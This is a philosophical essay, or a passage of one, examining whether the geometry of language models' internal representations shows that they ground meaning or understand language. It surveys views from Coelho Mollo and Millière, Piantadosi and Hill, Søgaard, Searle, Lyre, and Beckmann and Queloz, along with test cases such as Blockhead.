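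Coelho Mollo and Millière think human feedback can give a language model's internal states the function of carrying information about the world. In their simplified example, judges compare pairs of answers and always prefer the one with more truths and fewer falsehoods, and training makes the preferred answers more likely. States that carry information about the world persist because that information leads to true answers. Carrying it thus becomes their function, and they misrepresent the world when they are inaccurate.

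Real judges can reward only what they believe is true. If Poland moved its capital, many of them would still prefer "Warsaw" for the first few weeks. The disjunction problem therefore returns in a new form. Truth and the judges' beliefs nearly always agree in training, so it is unclear which of the two the model's states track. The problem is less serious if the judges look up the capital, because the reward then depends indirectly on which city it is. If they go by what sounds right, training favours answers that sound right, and the model's states may have the function of tracking what sounds right to the judges.

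It is also unclear how far the effect of feedback extends. A model arranges its colour words during pre-training, and people might never rate an answer about colour. Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that training may preserve an existing state as well as create one, just as natural selection preserves eyes. But this reply requires that the state contributed to answers that people rewarded. That would need to be checked for each structure, since knowing that the model received human feedback would not be enough to establish it.

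A commenter on the blog post raised another objection, that engineers also tune simple industrial controllers until they respond correctly to temperature or pressure, so a controller's states seem to have content for the same reason. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept this, because the content they have in mind is very basic. They say that having it doesn't amount to understanding language or having a mind.

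Millière and Buckner argue, more tentatively, that pre-training can be enough in limited domains, such as board games. Tracking the pieces on an Othello board is a good way to predict legal moves, so training favours internal states that track them. They regard the Othello model as a prime example of an exploited correspondence, because changing its internal representation of the board changes its predicted moves accordingly.

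Othello can't show that such a model reaches beyond its text, though, because the list of moves completely determines the board. If a clerk wrote down D3 when the player had moved to C4, the model would track the board implied by the record and have no access to the one on the table. A capital can change while the text stays the same, so the Polish example can separate two tasks that Othello can't.

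### Models that see and act

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that giving the octopus a camera, so that it can see the coconuts, would not necessarily solve its problem. In an early version of their paper, they imagine an implant that records everything a person senses and does from birth. A network trained to predict how these recordings continue would connect the word "coconut" with the look and feel of coconuts, but it would still only learn to predict the next item in its data, as a language model does. If training a model to predict text does not favor representing anything beyond the text, the same is true of training it to predict recordings.

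"The Vector Grounding Problem" concludes that images and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding. Feedback on text may be enough, and a language model that passes commands to a separately built robot doesn't gain new content just because the robot moves. Grounding depends on whether training selected the model's states for carrying information that leads to successful behaviour.

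Action makes a bigger difference when the training includes its results. Suppose training rewards a robot only when it fetches the red cup. Its success depends on the cup's colour, whatever people write about red, so the problem of text-only training doesn't arise. The disjunction problem remains, because the robot might be tracking its camera's pixel values instead of the cup's colour. Varying the light would help to separate the two, since the red cup produces different pixel values under a blue lamp but is still the right cup. If the robot learned to fetch it in any light, its training favoured states that track the cup's colour over states that track the pixel values.

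Coelho Mollo and Millière mention Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series as systems whose training connects images, language and movement in roughly this way. The case for content about the world is stronger for these systems than for BERT's colour words. When a language model works with an external memory, a planner and other tools, it is less clear which part of the system has the content, because each part may have a different history and so a different function.

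Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model could also track real features of the world without dividing it up as people do. For example, a robot that sorts fruit might develop a state that responds to a mixture of redness and softness, because the mixture predicts which fruit will bruise. That state could partly match a chart of human colour perception without being about colour.

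## What different accounts of understanding ask of geometry

Even if a model's internal states are about colours or months, the model may not understand what it reads about them. Philosophers disagree about what else understanding requires, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes researchers as deeply divided over whether language models understand.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) separates what understanding is from how we could tell whether a system has it. If understanding consists in having the right internal representations, or in a link between words and things, tests of behaviour will always be imperfect and researchers have to look inside the system. They don't have to if understanding consists in using language well. Many people who say they hold this last view usually call the test flawed when a machine passes a test of language use, so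 perhaps they had something internal in mind.

### Meaning as a role among other states

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) defend the theory that a concept's meaning is its role in a system's thinking, above all its relations to other concepts. Roughly, something is a postage stamp if you pay for it and attach it to a letter to get the letter delivered. We could recognise a stamp made of clear glass, or one that intelligent ants made out of pheromones, even if we had never considered such things. So the word's meaning can't be a list of the objects it refers to. "Justice" is also meaningful without an object to point at, as is "perpetual motion machine", which describes something that can't exist. Piantadosi and Hill therefore treat reference as one optional part of a word's role.

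Geometry matters more on the conceptual-role account than on most others. According to Piantadosi and Hill, we can work out what a system means only from how its internal states relate to each other, not from its architecture or training data. They cite word-vector analogies and the match between colour words and colour perception as evidence that language models have some of the right relations. They argue that the octopus on the telegraph line lacks part of the role of "coconut", such as what coconuts look like, but has other parts.

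However, the relations that make up a role are not distances. In Piantadosi and Hill's example, the symbol AND means "and" only if it combines with TRUE and FALSE in the right way. Suppose a network represents TRUE as 1 and FALSE as 0, adds two of these values, and outputs TRUE if the sum is above a threshold. The network computes "and" if the threshold is 1.5, because both inputs have to be true, and "or" if it is 0.5, because one true input is enough. TRUE and FALSE are the same distance apart in both cases, so no plot of them would show which operation the network performs.

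Distances are also symmetric, while many inferences, such as the one from "square" to "rectangle", go only one way. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025), which discusses the theory critically, notes that it applies most naturally to logical words, whose meaning we can state as rules of inference. For "and", the rules are that A and B together imply "A and B", and that "A and B" implies each of them. A vector's position doesn't specify these rules, though the vector can help a network follow them.

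The role account requires states that interact in the right ways, and different geometries can support the same interactions. Piantadosi and Hill write that language models differ from parrots in having "rich, causal, and structured internal states". Most of the geometric evidence they cite concerns how these states are structured, and much less concerns whether they are causal.

### Knowing what would make a sentence true

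Another long-standing view is that we understand a sentence if we know what the world would have to be like for it to be true. The young Ludwig Wittgenstein held a version of this view, and much formal work on meaning in linguistics starts from it. Someone who understands "the red cup is on the left" can look at several tables and pick out the ones where the sentence is true.

Geometry alone can't supply this ability. Suppose a robot represents red, yellow, green and blue as four evenly spaced points on a circle, in that order. We rewire its camera so that red things activate the point for green and vice versa. Red is still opposite green and next to yellow and blue, but the robot now calls ripe tomatoes green. The circle isn't necessary either. A robot with four separate colour detectors, whose representations are all at right angles to one another, could judge "the cup is red" without representing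 red as closer to yellow than to green.

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, uses the difference between roles and reference to sort the debate about language models into five positions:

1. Searle, Bender and Koller hold that language models have no semantics at all, only patterns in the order of words.
2. Piantadosi and Hill hold that they have inferential semantics, a grasp of how expressions relate to each other, but not reference.
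3. Lyre (2024), in *Understanding AI*, and Søgaard in earlier work argue that they have both, because the structure of their representations matches the structure of the world.
4. Mandelkern and Linzen hold that they have both, because their words belong to chains of use that lead back to things.
5. Coelho Mollo and Millière, among others, hold that they can gain reference through human feedback, which Søgaard takes to mean that only chatbots have it.

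Søgaard's objection to the last position is that feedback might happen to leave a model's weights unchanged, in which case the chatbot's words would refer to things while those of an identical model would not. Søgaard's own position, the sixth, combines structure with chains of use, because structure seems better suited to fixing what colour words refer to, and chains of use to fixing what names refer to.

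Geometry is central only to the claim that a model's words refer to things because its representations share the structure of those things. In support, Søgaard points out that a program can align the word vectors of two languages and extract a bilingual dictionary without seeing any translations, and argues that this would be impossible if the models had learned only how words relate to each other. But the program compares only the relations among words in one language with those in the other. Researchers have also done this with static embeddings, so the argument would imply that words in those embeddings refer too.

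Søgaard accepts that a match with images or other representations supports only a weak kind of reference, and that the match must help explain the model's success. To show that it does, Søgaard says models use cosine distances directly to draw inferences, and cites the experiment in which adding a vector turned "Poland" into "Warsaw". That experiment is evidence that a model uses a direction, which is different from using distances.

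### Skilled use in a shared practice

Wittgenstein later gave up the idea that meaning generally consists in picturing facts. He came to hold that words get their meaning from activities such as describing, warning and joking, in which other people can recognise a mistake. This view has led to two quite different accounts of understanding.

On one account, which *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* calls pragmatism, understanding language just means being disposed to use it in the right way, and no particular internal process is required. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) also takes a pragmatist approach, and finds the accounts based on internal representations and on reference too ill-defined to apply rigorously. Geometry can still be useful evidence for a pragmatist, because researchers can test a model on only a small share of the questions it might face, and knowing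 how it arrives at its answers helps predict how it will do on the rest.

The other account treats understanding as a matter of standing rather than skill. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, draws on the philosopher Robert Brandom, for whom language is a game of giving and asking for reasons. An engineer who says a bridge is safe takes on a commitment, so other people can ask for reasons, point out what the claim implies, and hold the engineer responsible if the bridge collapses. A language model can produce the same sentence, but according to Fenoglio only the people who read it can make it count as justified or mistaken.

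Fenoglio relies on the difference between matching a pattern and following a rule, which Saul Kripke illustrated with addition. Suppose a model represents the numbers up to 99 as a helix and always adds them correctly. It might be following the rule for addition, or a rule that agrees with addition up to 99 and gives 5 for anything larger. The observed points fit both rules. One could examine how the model's weights would handle larger numbers, but Kripke's reply is that this would show only what the model will answer, not what it ought to answer. On Fenoglio's view, only a community that corrects mistakes can settle that, so a richer internal representation brings a system no closer to understanding.

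This position is consistent, but it makes understanding independent of anything researchers could measure in a model or a brain. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system the required standing. Lyre, who also starts from Wittgenstein, thinks that language models are already acquiring some of it as people include them in conversation, much as children acquire it. Evidence about the models' geometry would not show which view is right.

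### Seeing connections

Wittgenstein also wrote of a kind of understanding that consists in "seeing connections". Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, use this phrase as the basis for three grades of understanding:

- **Conceptual understanding** connects the different appearances of one thing. Claude 3 Sonnet has a feature that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, in descriptions such as "the coloured bridge in SF", and in pictures.
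- **State-of-the-world understanding** connects things as they are connected in fact, like Michael Jordan and basketball. It may also involve keeping up with changes, as the Othello model does with the board.
- **Principled understanding** replaces a store of separate facts with a procedure that generates them.

To qualify for the lowest grade, a direction in activation space must respond when what it represents is present, respond at full strength only then, and affect the output. Being detectable by a probe isn't enough. When researchers amplified the Golden Gate Bridge feature and asked for the highest-calorie food at McDonald's, Claude answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge, so the feature meets the third condition.

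The main example of principled understanding is a small network that learned addition modulo 113, in which 55 + 71 is 13 because the count returns to 0 after 112. At first the network memorised its training problems and failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new problems rose to nearly 100%. Researchers found that it had placed the numbers on circles and was adding angles, as GPT-J appears to do with its helix. The count starts again without a separate calculation because 113 steps bring each circle back to its starting point.

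This network relies on its circles to get the answer, whereas Llama-3.1-8B does not use its circle of months when it adds six months to August. On Beckmann and Queloz's account, whether a model uses its circles matters more than how neat they look.

Large models rarely rely on one clean procedure. In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) describe how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates that the answer is near 92, another works out that it ends in 5, and together they give 95. Queloz and Beckmann therefore no longer look for understanding in a single place. On their revised account, a model understands if it has "sound" circuitry, reliably applies it to the right problems, and lets it control the answer. Circuitry is sound to the extent that its states non-accidentally match the structure of the subject and its processing uses that match.

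In their medical example, researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the case of a pregnant woman with high blood pressure and abdominal pain, and had it suggest another symptom to ask about. It suggested visual disturbances, and the internal path to this answer ran through a feature for preeclampsia, a dangerous condition that would explain all the symptoms. When the researchers suppressed that feature, Claude suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits a rival diagnosis. The relevant structure here is which features activate which others, not where preeclampsia is represented relative to other diseases.

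The requirement of control matters because a model can contain a sound procedure without following it. Beckmann and Queloz report research on syllogisms in which associations about content overrode a circuit that correctly processed logical form. The model was less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises were implausible.

Evidence that a model uses a structure to produce its answers doesn't show that it can learn a new one. Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, imagines two systems with the same map of six places and the same method for finding routes, so they give identical answers to every question about the map. Both then receive a report stating which of the 15 possible connections between six places exist in a new environment. One system can draw a new map from the report and the other can't. No test on the old map could have revealed this difference. Anyone who thinks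 understanding includes the ability to learn new concepts therefore needs evidence of learning, as well as evidence that the model uses the concepts it has.

### Conscious experience

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined someone who knows no Chinese in a room, following a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. The person's written answers are so good that people outside think a Chinese speaker wrote them, but the person doesn't understand any of them. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough to have a mind. He later argued that a state can be genuinely about something only if it is conscious or could become conscious.

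One reply to Searle's Chinese room argument was that a program could copy the activity of every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle answered that the person in the room could instead operate a huge system of water pipes, with a valve for each connection between nerve cells, and that neither the person nor the pipes would understand Chinese. If water flowed through the pipes in the same pattern as activity in the brain, measurements of the two would give the same points, distances and curves. On Searle's view, even a perfect geometric match with a human brain would therefore not be sufficient for understanding.

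Lyre separates meaning from consciousness, partly because priming experiments suggest that people process the meanings of words they haven't consciously seen. But these people are otherwise conscious, so Searle could reply that their unconscious processing depends on a capacity for consciousness. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) avoids some of this dispute by distinguishing functional understanding, roughly the ability to use information appropriately across tasks, from embodied and experiential understanding. Geometry is relevant to functional understanding but has little to do with experience, since word2vec produces much of the same geometry and is very unlikely to be conscious.

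None of these accounts makes a particular arrangement of points necessary or sufficient, but they differ about when it is evidence.

| Account | Is geometry necessary? | Is it sufficient? | When is it evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role among other states | No, but states must interact in the right ways | No | When it affects what the model infers |
| Knowing what would make sentences true | No | No | When it helps connect words to situations |
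| Disposition to use language well | No | No | When it helps predict answers to new questions |
| Standing in a shared practice | No | No | Never |
| Seeing connections | No, but some match in structure is | No | When the model uses it and it controls the answer |
| Conscious experience | No | No | Hardly ever |

### From geometry to understanding

People who infer understanding from geometry rarely spell out their argument. It seems to need these premises:

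1. The geometry of a model's representations mirrors the relations among the meanings of words.
2. If a system's representations have such a geometry, they have those meanings.
3. If a system's representations have those meanings, the system understands the words.

It would follow that the model understands the words.

The first premise is partly true, as BERT's colour words show, and none of the accounts has to dispute a modest version of it.

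Someone who thinks understanding requires knowing what would make sentences true will reject the second premise, because the rewired robot has the right circle but the wrong colours. Searle rejects it because of his water-pipe example. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds a version of the disjunction problem, in which models can have similar geometries without being sensitive to the same property.

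The practice accounts conflict with the third premise. If understanding is a skill or a standing, having meaningful internal states isn't enough. Queloz and Beckmann would also reject this premise, since a model may have the right states while other states determine its answer.

The role account is the most favourable to the argument, but it doesn't support the second premise as it stands. The networks for "and" and "or" represented TRUE and FALSE identically but gave them different roles. A role theorist would have to revise the premise to say that representations with the geometry have the meanings if the system uses that geometry to draw the inferences that go with them. Researchers can test for this use with interventions, and the result will depend on the case. The network that learned addition modulo 113 does well on this test, but addition modulo 113 is all it could understand. Llama's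 circle of months poorly explains how the model adds months, though the model might use it in some other inference.

### From vectors or flaws to no understanding

Those who argue the opposite often say that a language model is "only vectors" or "just matrix multiplication". This rules out understanding only if nothing that consists of arithmetic on vectors can understand, which is the point in dispute. Søgaard finds a similar gap in the argument that a model trained to predict word forms lacks semantics. That argument assumes that syntax can't give rise to semantics, which needs a separate defence.

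The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland made fun of such premises in 1990 by imagining someone who waves a magnet around in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that light can't consist of electromagnetic waves. We can't always tell by intuition what a fast or complicated enough process will amount to.

The argument would also apply to brains. A neuroscientist can record how fast a thousand nerve cells are firing, treat the rates as a vector, and describe thinking as a change in that vector. If such a description ruled out understanding, people wouldn't understand anything. A brain is more than the numbers that describe it, but so is a computer, which contains chips and electric currents. The sceptic then has to say what brains have that computers lack, and why understanding requires it. Searle offers a real argument by appealing to consciousness and the biology that causes it,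 but his argument doesn't depend on whether the computer works with vectors.

Queloz and Beckmann object that "only vectors" is also too coarse a description to be useful. Suppose a doctor asks a model about a puzzling case. The model multiplies matrices whether its diagnosis is brilliant or absurd, so that description doesn't help the doctor decide whether to trust it. A score of 95% on a medical benchmark doesn't settle the question either, because the case is unusual. The doctor needs to know whether the diagnosis depends on the causes of the disease or on superficial features of the wording. Queloz and Beckmann argue that anyone who draws this distinction has reintroduced the concept of understanding under another name. Their objection shows that the sceptic's description leaves out something important, but it doesn't prove that models understand, because a sceptic could accept the distinction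 and call it reliability.

A related argument infers a lack of understanding from flaws in the geometry, such as the kinks in the curve of years at the world wars. It also omits a premise, that understanding requires an accurate geometry. People would fail that requirement. Psychologists found in the 1970s that people tend to place Reno, Nevada, east of San Diego, California, because most of Nevada is east of California, though Reno is actually further west. Their mental map is organised partly by state, much as a probe on Llama-2 mostly separates places by country, but nobody concludes that they don't understand what a city is.

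An untidy set of mechanisms does not rule out understanding. Beckmann and Queloz suggest that people look for simple principles because they can't keep a thousand rules of thumb in mind at once. A language model can, so simplicity may be required only for human understanding. They acknowledge that others regard simplicity as essential to understanding.

The argument from flaws works only if a critic specifies which structure a task requires and how accurate it must be, and then shows that the model lacks it. The test-tube task would suit such an argument because it clearly requires comparing quantities. The kinks at the world wars would matter only for a task that depends on the exact spacing of years.

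### Geometry as part of a sufficient set

Something can be neither necessary nor sufficient for a result and still be an essential part of what produces it. The philosopher J. L. Mackie's example was a short circuit that burned down a house. The short circuit wouldn't have been enough without something flammable nearby, and a fire can start in other ways. But the short circuit and the flammable material were enough together, and this fire wouldn't have started without the short circuit.

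Geometry can contribute to an ability in the same way. In the network that adds modulo 113, the circles, the weights that add the angles and the weights that read off the result are together enough to produce correct answers. The other parts are useless without the circles. Another network could get the same answers without circles by carrying digits.

Lyre distinguishes three kinds of grounding for meaning, each of which comes in degrees. Functional grounding comes from the roles of a system's internal states, just as the rules of chess give a bishop its meaning. Social grounding comes from taking part in a language community, and causal grounding from contact with the world. Lyre credits language models with a decent amount of functional grounding, a weak form of social grounding and an indirect form of causal grounding, and concludes that they understand language in an elementary sense.

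Lyre bases the claim about causal grounding largely on representational geometry. The cited studies include the colour comparisons, which show that a model's representations match colours but not that the model uses this match. Static embeddings also match colours about as well as BERT does. The evidence for causal grounding is therefore weaker than Lyre suggests. Lyre also doesn't say how much of each kind of grounding is enough for "elementary" understanding, so the term could cover a great deal or very little.

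Treating understanding as a set of components makes it clearer how much a geometric finding shows. Suppose understanding colour words requires representing how colours are related, using those relations in inference, and having some link to coloured things. Finding a colour circle would then be evidence for the first component only. The same circle would be much stronger evidence of understanding in a robot that also fetched cups by colour and made worse choices when researchers distorted the circle.

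### Three test cases

Three imaginary cases help distinguish the accounts: a lookup table that contains a perfect answer to every possible question, a static embedding whose colour words form a perfect circle, and a person who knows a lot about colour but has never seen any. The accompanying table shows whether each one understands colour words under each account.

| Account | Lookup table | Static embedding | Person |
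|---|---|---|---|
| Role among other states | No | No | Yes, with a gap |
| Knowing what would make sentences true | Doubtful | No | Yes, but can't check by looking |
| Disposition to use language well | Yes | No | Yes |
| Standing in a shared practice | No | No | Yes |
| Seeing connections | No | No | Yes |
| Conscious experience | No | No | Yes, or only in part |

Philosophers call the lookup table "Blockhead", after Ned Block, who described such a system in 1981. It behaves perfectly but has no geometry. If we changed its entry for "Are ants insects?" to "no", its answer to "Are ants animals?" would stay the same, because its entries don't affect each other. It therefore contains no roles or connections. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a machine can understand according to accounts based on ability but not according to accounts based on internal models, and the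 lookup table is the extreme case. On the truth account, it would correctly judge any situation described to it, but only because whoever compiled it had already made the judgement.

A pragmatist can object that nobody could build the table. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token questions, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Lyre makes a similar point, and adds that transformers don't work like lookup tables. So the case is a problem for pragmatism as a definition of understanding, but much less of a problem for using behaviour as evidence of it. Any real system that answered so many questions well would have to compress what it had learned, and would probably have some of the structure that the table lacks.

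The static embedding has perfect geometry, but it is only a file of numbers and can't answer a question, recognise a tomato or correct a mistake. If a program used the embedding's distances to work out whether orange is closer to red or to blue, a role theorist could credit the program with a small part of the role of "orange", but the credit would be for what the program did with the circle. This case is the clearest reason for denying that geometry is sufficient for understanding, because all the accounts agree on it.

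The person who has never seen colour knows that orange lies between red and yellow, that ripe tomatoes are red, and that a red light means stop. They can also argue about colour, accept correction, and use an instrument to find out whether a cup is red. Piantadosi and Hill would say that this person's concept of red lacks one part, how the colour looks, and would be richer with it. Searle holds that understanding requires consciousness, and this person is conscious. Only a stricter view, on which nobody can understand "red" without having seen it, implies that this person does not understand the word. In 1982 the philosopher Frank Jackson imagined a scientist, Mary, who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room, and argued that she would learn something on first seeing red. But she could have understood the word before she learned what red looks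 like.

Lyre imagines someone called Papageno, who grows up in a bare room with books, radio and a telephone but no pictures, and considers his situation essentially the same as a language model's. The case suggests that a speaker, and perhaps a language model, can understand colour words without having seen colours. However, Papageno can hold the telephone, feel hungry, and hear that one voice is louder than another. When he reads that orange is between red and yellow, he can compare this with a sound whose pitch is between two others. A model trained only on text has no such experience, so we can't conclude that it understands colour words just because Papageno would.
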